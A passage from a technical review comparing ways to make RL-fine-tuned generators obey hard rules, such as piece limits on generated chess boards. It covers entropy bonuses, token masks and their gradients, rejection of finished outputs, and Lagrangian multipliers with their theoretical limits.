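Few of these studies measure whether outputs keep to a required form. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that when training on a small number of examples, a simple entropy bonus often made entropy explode, and the model then wrote incoherent text. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) used GPT-4 to score outputs from language-model agents for nonsense, repetition and filler. Suppressing sudden spikes in entropy reduced all three, which suggests that high entropy damages the text. However, the spikes arose in standard training runs and may not have come from an entropy bonus.

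Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the bonus more directly in *TRE*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with bonus coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and varied the maximum length of its answers. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy, while 0.01 lowered it by 30 percentage points. With a limit of 512 tokens, even 0.0001 no longer helped, and 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 points from a baseline of 64.12%, leaving almost no correct answers. On competition maths, all three coefficients reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

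They attribute this to the size of the vocabulary. A language model may have about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any point, and the bonus raises the probability of each one slightly. If the total probability of a fatal token is $\epsilon$ at every step, an answer of $T$ tokens avoids one with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 97% for 32 tokens, 93% for a chess board of 77 tokens, 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192. The KL coefficient was zero in these experiments, so no penalty kept the probability of unlikely tokens low.

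The accuracy figures don't show how much of the damage was to validity, because the scoring program checked format and answer together and gave 0 to both a broken equation and a well-formed wrong one. In the main comparison, which used a moderate coefficient of 0.001, the bonus changed accuracy by less than one point on either task, for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests that an entropy bonus can help. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown but hurt them on a set of maths problems. The paper attributes this to the bonus trading correctness for diversity, which is worthwhile when a problem has many correct solutions. *TSSR* (2026) describes a generator that writes molecules as strings of characters, where many strings are invalid, as with chess boards. The paper credits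 a group of training components, including an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, with improving the molecules' validity. The bonus might contribute by helping the model explore near-valid strings early in training, but the claim is about the whole group and doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

To address this, Huang and colleagues compute the bonus only over plausible tokens. In the better of their two versions, these are the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 99%. This raised the small model's Countdown accuracy from 64.12% to 66.96%. Extending the set to 99.9% lowered accuracy to 65.7%, which fits their view that the unlikely tokens cause the harm.

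The same remedy would be less effective at enforcing a piece limit. A stray token in an equation is usually implausible wherever it appears, but Q is an ordinary letter in a written chess position. If the model assigns substantial probability to a second white queen on some square, the restricted bonus still rewards it for not ruling that queen out.

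## Blocking forbidden tokens during generation

A token mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, so the policy can't break the rule no matter how much reward or entropy bonus it would gain. To enforce a piece limit, the program that runs the model only has to count the pieces.

### A counting mask for chess pieces

The program keeps a count for each of the 12 piece types, starting from zero, and repeats four steps for every square:

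1. Run the network on the string so far to get a logit for each token.
2. Set the logit of any piece type that has reached its limit to minus infinity.
3. Apply the softmax, which gives the blocked types zero probability and rescales the rest.
4. Draw a token. If it is a piece, add one to that piece's count.

Suppose the board already has a white queen, and for the next square the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to empty, 0.20 to another white queen and 0.20 to all other pieces together. The mask sets the queen's probability to 0 and divides the others by the remaining 0.80, which gives 0.75 for empty and 0.25 for the other pieces.

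The mask should cover only the 64 tokens that describe squares. In standard chess notation, Q also records White's right to castle on the queen's side, so blocking Q everywhere would prevent the model from recording that right for any board with a white queen.

Counting pieces takes almost no computation compared with running the network, but Feng and colleagues and Selkee and colleagues both impose the piece limit only through the reward. No published experiment appears to have included a counting mask on either generator, so the evidence on masks comes from other tasks.

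### The gradient under a mask

Let $S(h)$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to allowed tokens after a string $h$. The masked policy is then

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid h)/S(h) & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is forbidden} \end{cases}$$

The policy-gradient formula requires the log-probability of each output under the policy that produced it, here $\pi'$. Huang and Ontañón prove that using $\pi'$ gives a valid policy gradient, because for any given state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses the same masked gradient.

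In the four-token example, block D and suppose the policy draws A. The gradients of A's log-probability are:

| Probabilities used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Unmasked | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Difference | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.25 |

The last row is the gradient of $\log S(h)$, because $\log \pi(a \mid h) = \log \pi'(a \mid h) + \log S(h)$. It doesn't depend on which allowed token the policy drew. If training uses the unmasked probabilities by mistake, it adds this term, multiplied by the advantage, at every token. This lowers the forbidden logits when an output scores above average and raises them when it scores below average. For example, training on a dull board with one queen would raise the logit of a second queen, even though the mask blocks it.

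Mixing masked and unmasked probabilities also interferes with PPO, which limits each update by comparing an output's new probability with its old one. If the old probability is masked (0.33) and the new one isn't (0.25), the ratio is 0.75 before the policy has changed.

Huang and Ontañón tested applying the mask during generation but not when computing the gradient. The policy changed far more between updates, and on their largest map training took 49% of its time budget to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct gradient. On the smallest map, however, the agents trained with the wrong gradient earned the highest return.

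An entropy bonus should also use the masked probabilities, so that it doesn't reward uncertainty about whether to place a forbidden second white queen. It still rewards the policy for adding permitted pieces.

### Masks and penalties in games

Huang and Ontañón's 2020 experiment is still the reference point for comparing masks with penalties. They trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, in games of at most 200 steps. An agent received a reward of 1 when a worker picked up a resource and another 1 when the worker delivered it to a base.

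For each action, the agent must first choose a map square that holds one of its units. Usually only two squares do, so a random choice is valid 2 times in 16 on a 4×4 map but 2 times in 576 on a 24×24 map. Some agents trained with a mask on the choice of unit and target, while others trained without one and received a reward of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. All results below are averages over four random seeds.

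| Map | Return with mask | Best return with any penalty | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there a penalty of 1 led to a return of zero. On the larger maps, most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid units almost completely but gathered hardly anything. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time, while the others needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

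In μRTS, the mask mainly helped with exploration, by removing hundreds of useless options before the agent had learned anything. A mask would probably improve the chess generator's learning much less, because supervised training has already taught it to write legal boards, and most of its output stays within the piece limit even without a rule.

More recent results also show smaller gains. Zabounidis and colleagues compared masked and unmasked agents in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. Masked agents scored higher with all three network designs, by 30.4 to 26.9, 38.3 to 36.7, and 45.6 to 43.9. In a simpler version of the game, the largest design did slightly worse with the mask.

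They attribute the gap to shared parameters, which make what an agent learns where an action is invalid affect its behavior where the action is valid. One agent could descend only at a staircase but spent its early training elsewhere, learning that "descend" was useless. Its probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, then took a long time to recover. A mask avoids this because it applies no gradient to the forbidden logit.

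In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a mask. *VAM* (2026), a chess case study on controlling exploration during fine-tuning, ends an attempt and applies a fixed penalty when the agent picks an action outside the allowed set. It notes that as the penalty goes to infinity, the best policy never leaves the set. With any finite penalty, however, its "mask" is a soft penalty. Training also may not reach the best policy, as shown by the μRTS agents that earned nothing under a penalty of 1.

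### Running the model without its mask

Masked training gives the policy no direct feedback about forbidden tokens. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training lowers the probability of a valid action that turns out badly, but never does this to an invalid action. The policy may therefore keep a strong tendency to break the rule, which only becomes visible when someone turns the mask off.

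When Huang and Ontañón did this, their agents kept 84% of their return on the smallest map and 43% on the largest. They chose an invalid unit about 64 times per game on the smallest map and about 150 times on the largest.

Zabounidis and colleagues found that performance collapsed without the true masks. Returns in Craftax fell to −0.9 for all three network designs, and even in an easy corridor task they fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. The researchers found that the networks represented situations in nearly the same way whether an action was valid or invalid, because training never required them to distinguish the two.

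To address this, they train the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns the main task, and later use those predictions as the mask. The predicted mask is a hard constraint only where the predictions are correct. The largest network scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 48.8 with true masks.

A chess generator wouldn't need such a predictor because counting pieces is as easy after training as during it. The practical problem is making sure the counter runs wherever the model does. Selkee and colleagues published their model's weights, so if they had trained it with a mask, anyone could download the weights and run the model without the mask.

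Designers can at least measure the policy's hidden tendency to break the limit during training, with almost no extra computation. For each masked board, they can multiply the values of $S(h)$ at all its squares, then average the products over many boards. Masking divides a board's probability by this product, so the average equals the share of boards that would obey the limit if the same policy ran unmasked. If that share falls, the policy is relying more on the mask.

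### Masking changes the odds between permitted boards

A mask removes the forbidden boards, but it also changes how often the permitted ones appear. For example, suppose a board has two squares and a limit of one queen. The model puts a queen on the first square with probability 0.5. It puts a queen on the second square with probability 0.9 if the first has one and 0.1 if the first is empty.

| Board | No limit | Discard boards with two queens | Mask the second queen |
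|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, queen | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Queen, empty | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Empty, queen | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Empty, empty | 45% | 82% | 45% |

Discarding forbidden boards keeps the model's relative odds among the rest, so a lone queen is still equally likely on either square. With the mask, a lone queen is ten times as likely on the first square as on the second, because the mask acts only after the first queen is placed and then forces an empty square, to which the model had given a low probability.

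Researchers know this problem from grammar-constrained decoding, which uses token masks to make language models write valid code or structured data. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how, at each step, a parser reads the partial output and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method commits to the beginning of an output even if most of its likely continuations are errors, which raises the chance of producing outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

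*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 can only continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, and a model that assigns them equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With a mask, it writes 00000 half the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs the same as in the original model.

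The distortion can't exceed the violation rate $v$. The mask changes a board only when the model would otherwise have drawn a forbidden token, which happens on a share $v$ of boards. Moving at most a share $v$ of the output from some boards to others therefore turns the masked distribution into the one that discarding gives. In the two-square example, $v$ is 45% and the share that has to move is 41%. For the chess generator, that share is at most 35% at the worst violation rate Feng and colleagues saw, and at most 5% at the rate that remained with their piece rule.

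### Correcting the distortion

One correction gives each masked output a weight equal to the product of its $S(h)$ values. The board with a queen on the first square gets a weight of 0.1 and the other two get 1. Multiplying 50%, 5% and 45% by these weights gives 5, 5 and 45, which rescale to 9%, 9% and 82%. The drawback is that the program must generate several outputs to choose among them.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested such weights on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The baseline method generated ten masked outputs and picked the one from which the model could best reconstruct the input. Adding the weights raised the score by 1.2 points on classifying scientific abstracts and by 2.3 on finding names in text, but lowered it by 4.4 on translating English into sign-language glosses. Restoring the model's own odds doesn't always improve the output, since those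 odds may be poor to begin with.

Their main proposal is to correct the problem during training instead. The model generates outputs with the mask applied, and part of the reward is each output's average log-probability per token under the *unmasked* reference model. In the two-square example, the board with a queen on the first square would score −1.50 and the empty board −0.40. With masked probabilities, the board with the queen would score −0.35, higher than the empty board, because the mask raises the probability of its forced second square to 1.

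Tuccio and colleagues also use unmasked probabilities in the policy update, against the usual advice. The extra $\log S(h)$ term then moves probability towards the allowed tokens in outputs that score well, so the model learns something about the grammar. The trained model beat its untrained version on all three tasks and at all three model sizes, by an average of 9.8 points, when both used a mask and took the most likely token at each step. On finding names, a wider search with the untrained model still did better. The ablations vary the reward mix and the search settings but don't compare masked with unmasked updates, so the results don't show which is better.

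In a chess generator, the KL penalty could by itself correct the distortion from simple masking. With no other reward, the best policy within the limit is the one that diverges least from the reference model. If the reference model is unmasked, that policy is the distribution that discarding produces. In the two-square example, its divergence is 0.60, compared with 1.15 for simple masking. But if the program masks the reference model too, simple masking has a divergence of zero, and the KL penalty preserves the distortion. This follows from the definition of the penalty when it covers whole outputs, but none of the experiments above tests it.

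### Rules that are hard to write as a mask

A mask can only enforce a rule that the program can check on a partial output. Piece limits are ideal because the number of pieces never goes down during generation, so a partial board that exceeds a limit will still exceed it when finished. A mask on individual squares can't guarantee that a puzzle has a unique solution, because that depends on the whole board.

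The mask must also prevent dead ends, where no token leads to a valid board. Upper limits alone can't cause one, since the model can always leave a square empty. But if each side must have a king, the board can't be completed when one square remains and both kings are missing. To prevent this, the program has to block everything except kings once the number of squares left equals the number of missing kings. Even that isn't enough, because two kings can't legally stand next to each other and the last free squares might all be beside the first king. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* notes that the ordinary algorithm assumes at least one allowed token always remains, unless the program can go back and change earlier tokens.

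Diffusion models raise a different difficulty. The generator of Selkee and colleagues can fill several squares in one step, drawing each independently. If the board has no white queen and two squares filled in the same step each have a 20% chance of getting one, both will get one 4% of the time, although either queen alone would be fine. Even with the 256 steps that Selkee and colleagues used in evaluation, an average board would have about eight pairs of squares that share a step, if the 64 squares fall evenly at random across the steps.

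The program can fix this by sampling the squares within a step one at a time and updating the counts after each one, which requires no extra runs of the network. Filling one square per step also works. Feng and colleagues did that with MaskGIT, another of the models they tested before reinforcement learning, but they did it because filling the squares the model was most confident about first had produced mostly empty boards.

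Finally, a mask enforces only the rule as written. The piece limit is a proxy for natural-looking boards, but a board with all 32 permitted pieces satisfies it. If extra pieces make a position harder for the chess engine or raise the entropy bonus, training still rewards a masked policy for adding them until it reaches the limit for every type.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies this kind of mismatch between the enforced rule and the real target. When the rule matched the target, masking helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. The chess generators are smaller than both models, but their piece limit only roughly matches its target.

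### The cost of discarding finished boards

Rejecting finished boards that exceed the limit avoids most of these difficulties. Rejection preserves the model's relative probabilities for permitted boards, can't run into a dead end, and works no matter how many squares the model fills at once. It can also enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished board. Each accepted board takes an average of about 1.54 draws when 35% of boards violate the limit, and 1.05 when 5% do.

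The extra computation hardly matters for the chess generator, because only 2.5% of its boards qualify as puzzles after training and a user already generates about 40 boards for each puzzle. Selkee and colleagues similarly note that their own model is small enough that a user can generate many positions and filter out the bad ones.

Masks are a better choice than rejection when violations are very common or when outputs are long and take a lot of compute to generate. On the largest μRTS map, an untrained agent that chose squares at random would need 288 draws on average to find a valid unit. With rejection, the model must also finish a long answer before the program can discard it, even if the error came in the first line.

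As with sample removal, rejection during training can let violations become more common while the accepted boards look fine. At a violation rate of 92%, each accepted board would take an average of 12.5 draws. Designers can avoid this by withholding the reward from violating boards during training and rejecting any remaining violations after training. At the 5% violation rate that Feng and colleagues reached, rejection would remove every violation from the final output and require about 5% more generation.

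## Constrained optimisation with an adaptive multiplier

In constrained optimisation, the designer chooses what rate of violations to tolerate, and the training program searches for the penalty that produces it. Like a fixed penalty, this method acts through the reward, so it doesn't need a token mask. A mask has to run whenever the model does, and it only works for rules that a program can check on a partial output.

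### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The task is to maximise the other reward subject to a violation rate of at most $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w\,r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(y)] \le d$$

As before, $r$ is the score on the other objective, $w$ is its weight, and $c$ is 1 for an output that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The average of $c$ is therefore the violation rate $v$.

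Apart from the KL term, this is a constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is a book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. For a generator, the states are the strings written so far, and each action appends a token. The constrained version has several reward functions, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. One sets the objective, and each of the others has a threshold that its expected total must reach. Here the second reward function gives −1 to an output that breaks the rule, and its threshold is $-d$.

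The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective and charges a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for exceeding it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[w\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\right)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that a fixed penalty coefficient of $\lambda$ would produce. The remaining problem is to choose $\lambda$.

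Let $g(\lambda)$ be the value of the Lagrangian at that best policy. For any policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's objective. Therefore $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best value achievable within the limit, and the minimum of $g$ is the tightest such bound. Finding that minimum is called the dual problem.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive $g$ and its slope for problems with a KL penalty. With a cost of 0 or 1 and a single prompt, their results become

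$$g(\lambda) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{(w r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda d, \qquad g'(\lambda) = d - v(\lambda), \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{v(1-v)}{\beta}$$

where $v(\lambda)$ is the violation rate of the best policy at that $\lambda$. The second derivative is never negative, so $g$ has no false minima to get stuck in, and the violation rate falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta(d - v)$ from $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ can't be negative, the update is

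$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(v - d)\right)$$

If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the violation rate must be exactly $d$. The bracketed term in the Lagrangian is then zero, so the policy's objective equals $g(\lambda)$, and no other policy within the limit can achieve a higher objective.

In practice, training alternates between the two updates. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that holds the multiplier fixed for a set number of steps, averages the constrained rewards over those steps, and then adjusts the multiplier.

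Chittepu and Joshi's method keeps the language model frozen. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate how the average cost depends on $\lambda$. This cost can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search finds the right value. The method then generates several candidate answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

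### Following a changing reward

In the earlier worked example, 1% of the reference model's outputs break the rule, a violation gains 0.5 on the other objective, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With $w = 1$ and a penalty of 0.3, the violation rate is 6.9%. Suppose the limit is 2%, the step size is 1, and the policy reaches its optimum before each update. The first update is

$$\lambda = 0.3 + 1 \times (0.069 - 0.02) \approx 0.35$$

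and the violation rate falls to about 4.4%. After the fifth update the multiplier is 0.41 and the rate is 2.5%. From there, each update closes about a fifth of the remaining gap, and the multiplier settles near 0.43.

A designer who knew this number in advance could have fixed the penalty at 0.43 and obtained the same policy. The adaptive multiplier is more useful when the problem changes. The table shows the value it settles at after each change to the example, and what the violation rate would be if the penalty stayed at 0.43.

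| Change to the example | Multiplier settles near | Violation rate with the penalty fixed at 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 2% |
| Weight $w$ doubles to 2 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Half of violations gain 1, the rest nothing | 0.86 | 60% |
| Reference model breaks the rule half the time | 0.89 | 67% |
| $\beta$ halves to 0.05 | 0.46 | 4% |

The multiplier rises by 0.5 when $w$ doubles because the weighted gain from a violation also rises by 0.5. It would rise by the same amount if the policy discovered violations with twice the gain. The designer doesn't need to know the gain, or how it varies between violations, because the update uses only the measured violation rate.

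The fourth row shows that the multiplier also has to overcome the reference model's existing tendencies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect for human preferences. If the reference model gives a much higher probability to the response that people like less, the best policy under a KL penalty can still make that response more likely, even though the other earns more reward. The paper also addresses this by adding a constraint.

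In this example, the reference model breaks the rule only 1% of the time, but the limit allows 2%, so training doubles the violation rate and then holds it there. Whenever the rate is below the limit, the multiplier falls, and breaking the rule again increases the reward after the penalty. A fixed penalty of 1 would have reduced violations well below 1%. The adaptive multiplier would do the same only if the designer set a lower limit.

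At first, lowering the limit requires only a small increase in the multiplier, from about 0.73 for a limit of 0.1% to about 0.96 for 0.01%. But if $d$ is zero, no finite multiplier is enough, just as no finite fixed penalty is, so the updates keep raising the multiplier. They raise it more and more slowly, because each reduction in the rate makes the next update smaller. With a step size of 1, the rate in the worked example is about 0.01% after 1,000 updates and 0.001% after 10,000.

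### What an average limit allows

The update rule guarantees something about the training run as a whole. Taking the maximum with zero can only increase the multiplier, so each update adds at least $\eta(v - d)$. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} v_k \;\le\; d + \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

In the worked example, the multiplier rises by 0.13 in total, so the average violation rate over the first 100 updates is at most about 2.13%.

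This average covers many versions of the policy, but users receive only the final version. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that keep updating the multiplier while they operate. They warn that stopping the updates at some point doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. Developers therefore have to measure the final version's violation rate on new outputs.

Even if the saved model's rate is exactly 2%, the violations may all come from the same few prompts. Suppose breaking the rule adds 1.5 to the reward on 2% of prompts and nothing on the other 98%, and the reference model breaks it 1% of the time in both groups. A multiplier of about 0.49 brings the overall rate to 2%, but the policy then breaks the rule on 99.6% of outputs for the first group and on less than 0.01% for the second.

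This is the best policy under the limit, because it uses the permitted violations where they increase reward most. But the rule effectively doesn't exist for someone whose prompts belong to the first group. In a chess generator like Selkee and colleagues', where users can request tactical themes, the first group could be every request for a particular theme.

The problem is worse when the cost can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, study language models whose responses receive a learned harm score, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. They illustrate what they call safety compensation with two responses that score −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

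In one of their experiments, the starting model already had an average score below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. A violation count is less prone to this problem, because an output that obeys the rule scores 0 and can't offset a violation. With a limit of 2%, at most one output in fifty breaks the rule on average, however the violations are distributed.

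### Stricter versions of the limit

**Limits on each prompt.** Peng and colleagues replace each harm score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that very safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones. During training, they split each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses affect only the helpfulness part of the update, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty weighted by $\lambda$. With this method, the number of unsafe responses fell for the model with the misleading average.

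The proof that the new problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe lets $\lambda$ grow without limit. For a rule that an output either obeys or breaks, $\max(c, 0)$ equals $c$, so the method amounts to setting $d$ to zero. It would then have the same difficulty as before, because no finite multiplier is enough.

A less demanding option allows a violation rate of up to 2% on each prompt. This requires a separate multiplier for each prompt or group of prompts. In the example with two groups, the first would need a multiplier of 1.43 and the second none, and the overall violation rate would fall to about 1%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that tuning a multiplier for each prompt is tedious, and instead uses a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. It also argues that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because training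 would depend on the worst response.

**Limits that hold with high probability.** A model with a measured violation rate of 1.9% may still have a true rate above 2% because of sampling error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that accounts for this error. It first trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to stay within the limit. It then tests the model on prompts not used in training and computes an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model.

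The same test would work for the piece limit. Suppose a chess generator produces 15 boards over the limit in a sample of 1,000. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 2.1%, so it would fail if the maximum allowed rate were 2%. With 150 violations in a sample of 10,000, the bound is about 1.7% and it would pass. The 95% refers to confidence in the bound on the average violation rate, not to the chance that a particular board obeys the rule. Even if a model passes, its violations can still be concentrated on a few prompts.

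**Limits on the whole distribution of costs.** An average can also hide how severe the violations are. If 5% of boards have one surplus queen, the average is 0.05 surplus queens per board, the same as if 1% of boards have five. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the full distribution of the policy's costs with that of a reference policy, using a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. For surplus queens, this would mean that boards with at least one are no more common than under the reference policy, and likewise for at least two, at least three and so on. If each board's cost is simply 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the condition requires only that the violation rate not exceed the reference policy's.

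Dierking and colleagues use a different kind of distributional constraint. For questions on which people reasonably disagree, the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the reward while staying close to those shares. They show that the best policy changes the balance between perspectives but keeps the reward-optimal distribution of responses within each. A multiplier has a similar effect on two groups of outputs, those that violate the constraint and those that don't. It makes violations rarer but leaves the relative odds of any two violating boards unchanged, so the violating boards that remain are still mostly high-scoring.

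### Constrained problems that need randomness

All of these methods still add the rule to the reward with some weight. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If this is true, a suitable reward should exist for any constrained problem.

Szepesvári argues against this with a small example. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only the rewards from its next step count. If it starts on the left, it can stay, which earns 0 on each of two reward functions, or move right, which earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second. If it starts on the right, it earns +1 on both. The aim is to maximise the first reward while keeping the average of the second at zero or above.

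Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. The possible policies then include:

| Policy on the left | First reward | Second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Move 25% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Always move | 1.0 | −0.6 | No |

The best policy is to move exactly 25% of the time. It earns twice as much as the best policy that doesn't randomise.

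No weighted sum of the two rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. If the second reward has weight $\lambda$, moving earns $1 - \lambda$ and staying earns 0, so the agent should always move if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stay if it is above 1. At 1, moving 25% of the time is optimal, but so is every other policy, including those that break the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three options equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, but only choosing uniformly at random leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

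Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise stay in the centre as much as possible. It can't stay in the centre for two steps in a row or go directly from one outer region to the other. Choosing between the available moves with a coin toss solves the problem. The only fixed weights that could work make all three regions equally valuable, but then the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss to staying in one outer region forever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multipliers while the agent operates, and let the agent observe them. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent visits it.

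A generator with a KL penalty doesn't have this problem. The penalty makes the best policy unique for each $\lambda$, and that policy is already random. In the worked example, a multiplier of 0.43 always gives a violation rate of 2%. But the problem returns gradually as the KL penalty gets weaker, because small changes in the multiplier then have increasingly large effects on the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier has to rise by 0.44 to bring the violation rate from 90% down to 10%. With $\beta = 0.001$, a rise of 0.0044 is enough, and with no KL penalty the rate jumps from one extreme to the other.

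### Prohibitions and the continuity axiom

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a single reward can represent preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. Constrained problems violate two of the first four, independence and continuity.

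Independence requires that if A is better than B, mixing each with the same third option C doesn't reverse the order. The paper's counterexample has a base reward to maximise and a second reward whose average must not be negative. C earns 0 on the base reward and 1 on the second.

| Option | Base reward | Second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
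| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But C has enough slack to keep a mixture of B and C within the limit, so that mixture is better than a mixture of A and C. This is the same safety compensation, described in terms of preference theory.

Continuity matters more for absolute prohibitions. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a good puzzle, B is a dull but permitted board, and C is a board with a surplus queen. If surplus queens are absolutely forbidden, any gamble with a chance of C is worse than B, however small the chance, so no such gamble exists. (The paper's own example for continuity treats as infeasible an outcome that its table of rewards makes feasible, but the argument works if another of its outcomes takes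 that place.)

A scalar reward always lets a policy accept some risk of a forbidden board in exchange for more good puzzles. If a good puzzle earns 1, a dull board 0 and a forbidden board −100, then 100 good puzzles offset one forbidden board. A larger penalty only raises the number of good puzzles needed.

The natural way to express an absolute prohibition is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks policies by violation rate and uses reward only to break ties. This ordering satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory but not the continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend expected utility to goals with several dimensions.

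A lexicographic ordering, applied literally, would be a poor objective for an unmasked generator. A softmax policy's violation rate can always go a little lower, so under this ordering even the smallest reduction would justify losing any number of good puzzles. With a mask, every policy has a violation rate of zero, so the ordering reduces to maximising the reward.

A fixed penalty cannot represent a prohibition, but this matters less if the designer only cares about the optimal policy. If the penalty is larger than the biggest gain from any violation, every violating output scores below the best permitted one. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the optimal policy then never breaks the rule, even though the reward ranks some other policies wrongly. But training never quite reaches the optimal policy, and along the way it relies on how the reward ranks imperfect ones.

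### What strong duality provides

For constrained problems with a positive limit, the main reply to these objections is that a suitable multiplier usually exists. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the minimum of $g$ equals the best value achievable within the limits. This property, called strong duality, isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy.

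Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights and varying the limits trace out the same trade-offs. For a generator, a simple argument shows why. If a fair coin toss before each output decides which of two policies produces it, the mixture's violation rate and average reward lie halfway between those of the two policies. A biased coin can reach any other point on the line between them. The achievable combinations of violation rate and reward therefore form a convex set, and a straight line with a suitable slope $\lambda$ can touch that set at any point on its upper edge.

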